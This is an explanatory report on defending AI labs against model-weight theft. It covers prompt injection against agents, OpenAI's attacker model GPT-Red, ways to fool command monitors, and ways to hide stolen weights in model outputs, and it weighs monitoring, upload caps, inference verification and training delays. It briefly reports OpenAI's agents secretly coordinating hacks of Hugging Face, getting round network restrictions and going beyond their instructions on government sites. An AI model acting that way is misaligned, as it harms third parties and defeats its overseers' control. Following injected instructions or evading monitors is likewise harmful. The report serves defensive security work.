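The Shai-Hulud worm's source code came with instructions, and TeamPCP and a criminal forum offered money to whoever did the most damage with it, according to SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code*. In August, Australian police charged two men over their alleged part in the group (Cluley, *Shai-Hulud hackers*). By then its attacks had exposed more than 500,000 credentials, according to Waqas (*Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks*, 2026). The arrests did not stop the worm. One version looked for credentials in 469 places, including the settings of AI tools (The Hacker News, *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means*, 2026), and in October the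 worm turned up in another package (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026).

AI can help both attackers and defenders when credentials are stolen. A small gang can't examine half a million credentials by hand, but a model could quickly pick out those that belong to a lab's staff or suppliers. A lab can use models to notice the theft sooner and cancel the credentials. But if a login system is weak, like the one behind OpenAI's help forum, an intruder can act as an employee without stealing a credential.

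### Buildings and hardware

Stealing a disk from a data centre still requires a person to carry it out. A model could help that person plan the visit or impersonate a contractor, and it could help guards by monitoring cameras and comparing entry records with work schedules. Both sides gain modestly, and physical security still depends mostly on locks, guards and searches.

Thiergart points out that a lab would be easier to protect if its engineers and computers were on one guarded site, but that few engineers would agree to move to the desert. Labs therefore have to let engineers control computers remotely, and to protect the offices, the data centres and the connections between them. She also thinks there is no time to move AI hardware manufacturing to the United States, so labs will have to install equipment that many people abroad have handled, and add other controls in case someone has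 tampered with it.

Hardware can also leak information while working normally. Chips draw varying amounts of power and give off faint radio signals, and researchers have long been able to recover encryption keys by measuring these. Such leaks tend to be slow, so they are a greater risk to small secrets than to large ones. At 1,000 bits a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. An attacker who got the key would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, so a hardware leak is most dangerous when combined with another route.

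AI should help attackers recover secrets from noisy measurements, because this is a pattern-finding problem. But the attacker must first get close to the machine or compromise something connected to it, and a lab can run the same analysis on its own equipment before installing it. No publicly known theft from an AI lab has used this method.

### AI agents as a way in

A lab's own AI agents give attackers another way in. Agents like those described in OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) can run on a schedule, use a company's apps and files, and take action in them. Whoever controls an agent also gets its permissions, as with the employee's Codex account that Hacktron took over. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes a similar point about the company's browser agent, which it says becomes "a higher-value target" as it helps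 its user more.

Attackers can try to control an AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. OpenAI calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem". Programmers can't remove a model's tendency to follow misplaced instructions by correcting one line of code, as they can with a memory flaw. A lab's agents also have to read a lot of text written by strangers, including bug reports and documentation for outside software.

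*One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), by the security company Zenity, reports a flaw in ChatGPT's workspace agents called AgentForger. An employee who clicked on a specially made ChatGPT link could unknowingly create an agent that took its orders from an attacker. The agent could use every app the employee had already connected, such as email, file storage and workplace chat. It could keep running long after the click and send similar links to colleagues. The attacker could also switch off the agent's requests for approval while setting it up, so those requests gave little protection.

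Zenity reported the AgentForger flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it within four days. Nobody detected any abuse before the fix, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*. The fix was quick because AgentForger was an ordinary web flaw. ChatGPT acted on instructions in a link, and OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried them. That fixed AgentForger, but an agent with the same permissions can still encounter hostile instructions in an email.

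OpenAI responded to that wider problem by training GPT-Red, a model that attacks its other models. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it made a defending model fail, for example by getting it to follow an injected instruction. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a test where human testers succeeded in 13%. It also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

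OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Direct injection usually means text that the attacker sends straight to the model. Instructions hidden in web pages and developer tools are a greater concern for labs. For these, OpenAI says only that its latest model scores above 97% on several tests, so the failure rate could be almost 3%. Even if each attempt had only a 0.05% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

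The 0.05% figure also measures resistance only to the attacker that the model trained against. Another attacker may use methods that GPT-Red did not find, and OpenAI reports that it kept finding new threats as it scaled up the training. Still, this is one of the clearer cases of AI helping a defender, because the company found the weaknesses before releasing the model and could train against them. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red publicly for fear of misuse, so it is another valuable model that the company must protect from theft.

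A lab can also restrict what a fooled agent can do. In June OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an optional Lockdown Mode that limits the chatbot's connections to outside services, so that a hijacked model has fewer ways to send data out. The Hacker News noted that the mode disables or limits some useful features.

Coding agents create a different problem by writing so much code. If Anthropic had kept the same number of human reviewers while its code output grew eightfold, each line would get an eighth as much human attention, and someone trying to slip in a malicious change could hide it among many more ordinary ones. Automated reviewers fill much of the gap, but they are models that read untrusted text, so an attacker can target them with hidden instructions too.

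Criminals are already targeting these tools. The published TeamPCP worm contained code that changed the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code so that the malware would run whenever the assistant started, according to OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*. An account that had copied the worm also displayed text meant to stop Claude from analysing the page. This trick makes a model's safeguards obstruct defenders, as happened by accident at Hugging Face.

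### Is a lab harder to defend than other companies?

An AI lab can't keep its researchers away from the models a thief wants without slowing their work. They change models, compare experiments and build on colleagues' results, often several times a day. Secret government programmes tell each employee only what their task requires, which limits the damage any one person can do. Thiergart argues that applying this strictly would make the labs too unproductive to stay competitive. In May 2025 she said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers, though she expected labs to scale this back. Research systems also change constantly and grow more complex, and labs have to defend each part they add.

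On the other hand, a lab has few things whose theft would be catastrophic. It can accept a break-in at a help forum that connects to nothing important, and concentrate its protection on the handful of places that hold model weights. Researchers who need to run a model may not need to copy it. Labs also get the best defensive models first, and can spend more than almost any other target. OpenAI says that training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training.

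This reply is convincing for the weights but weaker for research secrets, which are much more widely spread. Google is one of the world's richest companies, but Ding still took its chip designs a few pages at a time. Money also doesn't ensure that a defence reaches every machine in time. OpenAI had a package rule, but the two employees' devices lacked it.

Having the best models gives a lab an advantage, but attackers can try to fool the models that defend it. To catch intruders, a model has to read the lab's logs, code and messages, some of which an attacker may have written. The more systems a lab lets its defensive agents see and change, the more an attacker gains by fooling one of them.

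## Could AI make stealing model weights nearly impossible?

Security engineers have long known how to protect a secret far better than most companies do. They can review every command an administrator runs, give each program only the permissions it needs, prove that important software lacks certain flaws, and keep the machines that hold the secret disconnected from other networks. Few companies do all this, because it takes too much skilled labour or slows everyone down. AI could make the labour much cheaper.

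### Paying for old precautions with AI labour

Shlegeris (2024) made this argument in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. People who worry about the theft of model weights expect the danger to be greatest when AI is very powerful, and Shlegeris pointed out that the labs will have that AI too. He concentrated on insiders, because most outside attackers first have to impersonate one, and left aside the use of AI to find flaws in software.

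Shlegeris proposed having a model read every command an engineer types before the computer runs it. The model would block very suspicious commands and alert another employee, and would flag mildly suspicious ones for later review. If 1,000 engineers each ran 300 commands a day and a person needed a minute to check each one, the lab would need 625 full-time reviewers. If a model could check each command for a cent, checking them all would cost $3,000 a day.

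A lab could also take dangerous permissions away from people altogether. Administrators would describe what they wanted in English, and an AI would write the command. A skilled attacker might write a command whose harmful effect a monitor would miss, but would find it harder to persuade an AI to write one. AI could also set narrower permissions for programs. Linux has had tools for this for years, but Shlegeris says that hardly anyone outside the military uses the strictest of them, SELinux, because it is tedious to configure. One script may need 100 lines of permissions and several rounds of debugging, and a model could do this work quickly.

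An insider might trick the monitoring model. Shlegeris replied that insiders can't practise on it safely. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, someone who can try 100 times without consequences will almost certainly succeed, but an employee fired after one failure has only the 10% chance. This protection is weaker against an outsider with a stolen login, who loses only the login. Insiders can also practise at home on public models.

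Readers of the post raised practical objections. One wrote that monitoring needs good logs, which are expensive to collect, and that engineers who know the lab is watching one command window can use another program. Tighter permissions also force people to change how they work, and staff at a lab racing its competitors may threaten to join one of them if security slows them down. The same reader thought people would accept the change if asking an AI was faster than doing the job themselves. Working through an AI was a distant prospect in 2024, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so many engineers already do it.

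Another reader warned that an attacker who fooled the AI guardians could have them delete logs or invent evidence against an employee who had noticed something. A model that can only pause a command and call a person is much less dangerous, because fooling it would leave an attacker no better off than with no model there at all.

Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether these measures would radically reduce the overall risk. He was more confident that they could make it much harder for insiders to take large amounts of data.

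### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property. For example, a program might store ten numbers in places 0 to 9 and return whichever one a user asks for. It must never read memory outside those places, because someone's password might be there. The programmer adds a check that refuses any request for place 10 or above, and a tester who tries 3, 9, 10 and 5,000 sees nothing wrong.

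A proof has to show that every request that passes the check is between 0 and 9. The attempt to prove this fails because −1 also passes, which exposes the flaw. Once the program also refuses negative numbers, the proof is easy. If requests are 32-bit numbers, the proof covers all 4.3 billion of them without anyone running the program.

Proofs about real software are much longer. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. A small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. Brockman also expects OpenAI's models, which are very good at mathematical proofs, to verify software that people never could.

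Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to patch some libraries before it could complete the proofs.

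The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these tests that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory error or a failure of the program's own checks. Fuzzing can only try some of those inputs. Starting from existing tests probably saved a lot of work, because they already defined what must not happen.

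The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash, so Claude did not do 123 times the work of the seL4 team. A closer comparison comes from Theorem, which had AI translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on verified programming from one proof language to another. This took about two person-days, roughly 350 times less than the estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. With the same saving, seL4 would take about three working weeks instead of 20 person-years. A kernel is much harder than a textbook, so this is an optimistic guess.

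*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the project, about 5,000 times as many as seL4 needed. Nobody will read them all, but people can trust the result if they trust the proof checker and know exactly what the proofs state.

The proofs apply to a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a chip design much less common than x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering the behaviour of a complete x86 program running on Linux. Its authors believe it is the first such proof to be published. They used leading AI models with expert guidance, and worked on the compiled program so that they didn't have to trust the compiler, the software that translates source code for the chip.

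In Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, a proof of memory safety would have ruled out the flaw in the image decoder but not the one in OpenAI's login system, because a program can let in the wrong person without any memory error. To catch the login flaw with a proof, someone would first have had to specify that signing in to the forum must never give access to another person's ChatGPT account.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that deciding what to prove is now the bottleneck. They discuss how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic asked Opus 5.5 to describe some of the company's software in a proof language and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They agree the bugs were real but say such an exercise can't establish that the code is correct. Their firm sells verification services, so it benefits if the work still needs experts, but the login flaw supports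 their point.

A proof that a program is correct also depends on the software and hardware that run it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The proof did not cover the software that runs programs written in the proof language Lean, and the author found a memory flaw there. A proof about software does not stop a chip from leaking a key through its power use, or an employee from copying files with a program that works correctly.

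A lab could get the most from verification by applying it to a few small programs that everything else depends on. One good candidate is the gateway through which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Its most important property is easy to specify, namely that no more than a set amount of data gets out each day.

### How much data may leave?

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If only one gigabyte a day can leave the machines that store it, copying the whole model out takes 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Ryan Greenblatt discusses this idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

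A cap works by slowing the theft until the stolen copy is out of date. If open-weight models stay at most seven months behind the best closed ones, the upper end of AISI's estimate, a thief who needs longer than that might as well wait for an equally capable open-weight model. A cap just under five gigabytes a day would cause that delay. The lab should set the cap lower, because a thief could shrink the files by storing each parameter less precisely. Using half a byte per parameter would cut the 1,000 days to 500.

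The limit has to apply to the lab's total traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and has each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, so a one-gigabyte cap on each server would not stop the theft.

Researchers could probably work under a tight cap on outgoing data. At four bytes per token, one gigabyte holds 250 million tokens of text, which is plenty for results and charts. The lab would need a separate, closely guarded procedure for moving a finished model to the data centres that serve customers. The cap does little to protect research secrets, which are far smaller than the weights.

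A public service can't work under such a cap. A service that sends customers a trillion tokens a day emits four terabytes, enough for four copies of the model. The lab could only lower the limit by turning customers away.

### Checking that answers really come from the model

An intruder who controls the servers could hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and the server picks one at random. A compromised server could instead use the choice to encode data, for instance by writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer could then recover the data from answers that look normal.

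Inference verification leaves much less room for this. Inference is the process of running a trained model to produce answers. The server's random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so the same model, request and seed should produce the same answer again. Rinberg and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. A gateway records each request, its answer and the seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random.
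3. The trusted server runs the model again and compares its tokens with those the customer received.
4. Security staff investigate if the differences are too large.

The check takes less compute than producing the answers did, because the trusted server checks only a sample of them and can test every position in an answer at once. A stricter method would require the server running the model to attach a mathematical proof that it ran the model correctly, but for a model the size of Llama 2, the proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

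Replaying an answer does not always reproduce it exactly. Chips round numbers as they add them up, and the order of the additions can vary with how busy the server is. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the replay may therefore pick a different one. An attacker can hide data among these rounding differences, but far less than without the replay check. In a test on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to under 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

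A busier service gets less protection. With four terabytes of traffic a day, a 0.5% leak is 20 gigabytes a day, so an attacker who controlled every server could copy the model in 50 days. To make the copying take seven months, the lab would have to cut the leak to about 0.12%.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, studied how to distinguish slow theft of model weights from the mismatches that occur without theft. In their tests of four open-weight models, 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm at every mismatch would be useless. They built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers and gives more weight to mismatches between tokens whose scores were not close. If the live traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set up the monitor, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%,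 however long it runs.

The monitor always caught attackers who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied. With one model, the monitor caught every such attack at 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers, but with another it caught none, even at 0.030 bits per token.

At 0.030 bits per token, a service sending a trillion tokens a day would leak nearly four gigabytes a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 260 days. This assumes that the attacker controls every server and that the monitor still notices nothing after far more answers than the researchers tested. The method protects weights much better than small secrets, because a 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers.

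It also depends on other defences. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with the records, predict which answers the lab will check or control the trusted server. They also exclude physical theft and leaks through signals such as timing or power use. The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives a thief another copy to target, although the lab can isolate it far more strictly than a server that answers customers.

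In October 2026 Anthropic said it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, had co-written both research papers. While building the prototype, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one very rare and harmless fault. A signature shows that nobody changed the tokens after the server signed them, but not whether the server was compromised, so the lab still has to rerun some answers. Anthropic hasn't published what share of its traffic it checks or how much data could still leak.

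### Cutting the machines off

A lab could avoid much of this by keeping its models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any other network. An intruder who had broken into a help forum or an employee's laptop would have no route to the weights. Staff would have to work inside the isolated environment, and bringing in software or taking out results would be slow.

In April 2026 Anthropic started a project to find out what this would cost. By May it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase from May to the end of September and moved people to its broader hardening programme.

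In October the company reported that it had largely achieved the aims of that phase. It had built prototype environments and tried real types of work in them to measure how much productivity would be lost. It had also examined the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it needed and begun to introduce some of them. Anthropic now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

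This is progress, but it doesn't show that the doubts in May were wrong. Inference is easier to isolate than research, because its software changes less often and its servers mainly receive and send text. Those servers must still answer customers, so they can't be fully air-gapped. Anthropic hasn't said how much the prototypes slowed its researchers, which was the main question. It also did little on the matching physical security, and an air gap doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the machine.

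Isolation may be useful sooner for testing dangerous models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts thought air-gapped test environments might now be essential, because OpenAI's agents had got round ordinary network restrictions. By then, OpenAI had found that the agents had compromised four services in total. Isolating a test environment is also less disruptive, because it has no customers to serve.

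### What a lab could rely on today

| Protection | Stage by late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of code and security alerts | In use | Published rates of missed attacks |
| Limits on outgoing data | In use at Anthropic | A way to apply a tight cap to public services |
| Machine-checked proofs | Finished for parts of many libraries | Proofs for the programs that guard weights |
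| Inference verification | Prototype on Anthropic's live service | A measured limit on leaks from a leading model |
| Isolated environments | Prototypes at Anthropic | The cost to research, and physical security |
| Weights that run only on approved hardware | Open standard with a demonstration | A test on real chips |
| AI approval of every command | Argued for | A trial at a lab with people trying to fool it |

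The hardware standard comes from the company OPAQUE. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration uses made-up evidence instead of real chips. If the standard works on real chips, a thief who copied the weights could not run them on unapproved hardware, so it would help even after the other defences had failed.

These protections could make copying a whole model over a network so slow that few attackers would bother. The arithmetic is sound, and the approach doesn't require the lab to find every flaw in its software. But the lab would have to enforce the limits on every machine that holds a copy of the model, including those its researchers use every day, and no lab has shown that it can do this without badly slowing research. The limits also wouldn't stop a spy from bribing someone to carry out a copy on a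 disk.

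## Should a developer delay training until its security catches up?

Anthropic may need stronger defences before it has finished building them. It thinks its models could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or at least speed it up dramatically, as soon as early 2027, but its broad hardening programme isn't due until July 1, 2027. In its roadmap, Anthropic lists the goals it expects to have mostly met by the time its models can do such work. The list includes the central records of AI development and the projects on isolation and inference verification, but not the hardening programme.

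The models may be ahead of schedule. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said, some weeks before the end of November, that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The hardening programme will therefore finish at least seven months after the models reached that threshold.

A lab whose security has fallen behind can narrow the gap by speeding up its security work or by training its next model later. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was trying both.

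### Why the order matters

A model is worth stealing from the day its training ends, and the copies a lab saves during training may be worth stealing sooner. The model takes longer to improve the lab's defences. It may find a flaw in minutes, but isolating a cluster or replacing a login system can take months. Until that work is done, the new model's weights are protected by defences the lab built with help from older models.

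Suppose pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, takes three months. If Anthropic had started in mid-November, it would have had a new model to protect by mid-February, four and a half months before the hardening programme is due. Starting on January 1 moves that date to April 1 and cuts the gap to three months. The company would have to wait until April to start to close the gap completely. The length of pretraining is a guess, but each week of waiting shortens the gap by only a week, however long pretraining takes.

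Delaying training gives a developer time to separate networks, limit outgoing data and fix known flaws, which staff can do with the models they already have. It doesn't help them find flaws that only the next model could find, because those will stay hidden until somebody trains a model that good.

Rules about releases come too late to prevent theft, because a model can be stolen before it is released. Anthropic's earlier policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that governments should be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. Amodei now also wants governments to be able to block training when a model's capabilities exceed what its security can handle. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei wants auditors to use simulated attacks to test how well labs protect their weights.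 Such tests could measure how hard it is for an attacker to reach the weights, which labs have not published.

### What Anthropic changed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation and describes what Anthropic has done without waiting for it. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

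*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including several of the most senior leaders, from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company had already transferred dozens of other technical staff out of those teams. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which carries a report from TechCrunch, describes some of the security work.

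| Measure | What it does about theft of the weights |
|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The next model's weights exist for less time behind weaker defences |
| Highly restricted clusters for sensitive models | Leaves an intruder fewer routes to the weights |
| Replacing outside software with Anthropic's own | Removes some routes through suppliers |
| More than 18,000 security issues fixed | Removes flaws, though their severity is unclear |
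| Limited internal use of one frontier model until further tests | May reduce the number of people and systems that handle it |
| No general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Nothing directly, since it addresses misuse by customers |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Nothing directly, but defenders can use the model first |

The restricted clusters are probably the most valuable item, because they help however an intruder first gets in. Replacing outside software deals with a route attackers have used, since the image decoder in OpenAI's forum and the TanStack packages both came from outside developers. But Anthropic's replacements will also have flaws, and fewer outsiders will be looking for them.

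The release pause has security drawbacks. A model that stays inside the company is more valuable to a thief than one that anyone can pay to use, and the software maintainers Anthropic depends on may have to wait longer for a better tool. The pause still makes sense if the filters are too weak, since a release would immediately let attackers use some of the model's skills.

Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using the announcement as cover would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. Reassigning more than 100 capable people would also be a wasteful way to fake a pause. Anthropic has begun working with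 independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could check how it was using its chips and whether security had improved enough for training to start in January, which Anthropic otherwise judges for itself.

### How much time does the delay gain?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disagreed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates of how much different measures would delay later milestones.

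| Measure | Median estimate of the time gained |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months before the same two milestones |

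The figures for the longest wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI system. Lifland said the uncertainty was high and that the model probably slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

The delay gains so little because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so researchers can keep finding better training methods and apply them when the big run starts. Amodei expects this to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. His estimate and Lifland's can both be right, because the next model could arrive several weeks late while the dangerous capabilities a few models later arrive almost on schedule. A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effect accumulates.

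The delay therefore gives the security team most of six extra weeks to protect the next model, but only a few extra days to protect the more dangerous models after it. It is still useful if the team spends the weeks on defences that will protect every later model, such as restricted clusters, but much less so if the team spends them fixing a backlog of minor flaws in code that will soon be replaced.

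Anthropic says its 14-day wait covers only research meant to improve future models. Unlike a training delay, it therefore lets staff use the new model for security and alignment work from the first day. Two weeks is enough to scan the company's systems and fix flaws in its own code. Open-source maintainers also took about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Anthropic reported. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow for slower cases, such as the 67-day patch gap behind Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI. Anthropic calls its shorter wait an experiment and may extend it.

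### How far did OpenAI slow down?

OpenAI slowed its research before Anthropic did, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026), OpenAI engineers told a security conference in early August that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve its security and its monitoring of agents, and that many teams had put other work on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the pause covered only some training.

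It didn't last long. By September 11 OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's users were taking up so much computing power that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also reports that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, which might be hard to agree on.

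On September 25 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Yet the next day it released a different model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026).

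A developer can consistently pause training while releasing a model it has already trained, but the release limits what the pause achieves. OpenAI's best models kept getting better at cyberattacks, and by December they could reliably break into AISI's hardest simulated network. OpenAI's halts were also responses to what its agents had done. The halts gave its engineers time for security work, but OpenAI did not state better protection of model weights as a condition for ending them.

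Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. Deutscher reports that they described delaying their next flagship model, much as Anthropic had described delaying its own. They also wrote that progress beyond certain levels of capability should require proof of sufficient safeguards. If both companies do delay, each loses less by waiting because its closest rival is waiting too.

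### What security and delay cost alignment research

Alignment researchers want the strongest models they can get, both to study and as assistants. In *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay on what success at AI safety would involve, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman wrote that the company's safety work depended "in large part on our access to frontier technology". A lab that delays training a model by six weeks must wait six weeks longer to use it for that work. If rivals don't wait, the lab has less time to use the model before somebody else builds something dangerous.

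Strict security also slows researchers, and unlike a delay, it does so every day. If working on an isolated network made a research team 20% slower, the team would lose about ten weeks of work a year, more than Anthropic loses to its delay. Anthropic hasn't published how much its own prototypes slowed researchers. Monitoring slows people less when it only records what they do than when it makes them wait for approval.

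Theft does far more harm than any of this, because it ends the lab's control over the model and, as Ladish warned, a thief could use a copy to develop more powerful AI. The lab would still have its own copy, but it might have to rush research that it had planned to do carefully.

If a six-week delay lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, it is worthwhile as long as a theft would do more harm than losing 60 weeks of careful research (6 ÷ 0.10). Most people who worry about stolen weights would probably agree that a theft would be that harmful. If the delay lowers the chance by only one point, a theft would have to be worse than losing 600 weeks, or more than eleven years. A lab should therefore be able to name the defences that a delay would give it time to put in place before training.

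The staff transfers also put more than 100 extra people to work on alignment and security. In six weeks, they may do more for alignment than the delayed model would have, though they will need time to learn the work. Research leaders who know how the training systems fit together should be especially useful in restricting those systems without making them unusable.

### Does a pause help if rivals carry on?

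If one lab delays training, attackers can still use other companies' models, and open-weight models keep improving about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Constantin noted that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

If the length of the security tasks that attackers' models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it grows by about 23% in six weeks. A lab that pauses for that long has to strengthen its defences enough to more than offset that growth. Fixing flaws one at a time might not be enough, because a better model can find the next one. A tight limit on outgoing data works about as well against a slightly stronger attacker as against the current one, provided the attacker can't break into the machine that enforces it.

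A lab that pauses training can still defend itself with current tools. Anthropic still has Mythos 5.2, its smaller experiments continue, and it could in principle use a rival's model to look for flaws that Claude misses. But it loses the chance to search with a much better model before anyone else has one. A lab that made no progress for four to seven months would lose its whole lead over open-weight models. Six weeks is between a fifth and a third of that lead.

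A pause also does less for the public if a rival with weaker security trains an equally capable model, because a thief could steal that model instead and do the same damage. Anthropic's own secrets would still be safer, and its customers would benefit. The pause helps most while the lab is clearly ahead, since no comparable model exists to steal until the lab trains one. Waiting also does the least harm to the lab's competitive position while it has that lead.

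The leading lab may not want to delay training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81 billion, so it now has public shareholders who may be less patient. A legal requirement to delay would remove some of the pressure to keep training by making American rivals wait too, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

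### The case for stopping for longer

Amodei opposes stopping entirely, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and its benefits are great. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long American companies could wait on their own.

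Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from that short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. No American lead is that long, so he thinks the slowdown has to be international. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

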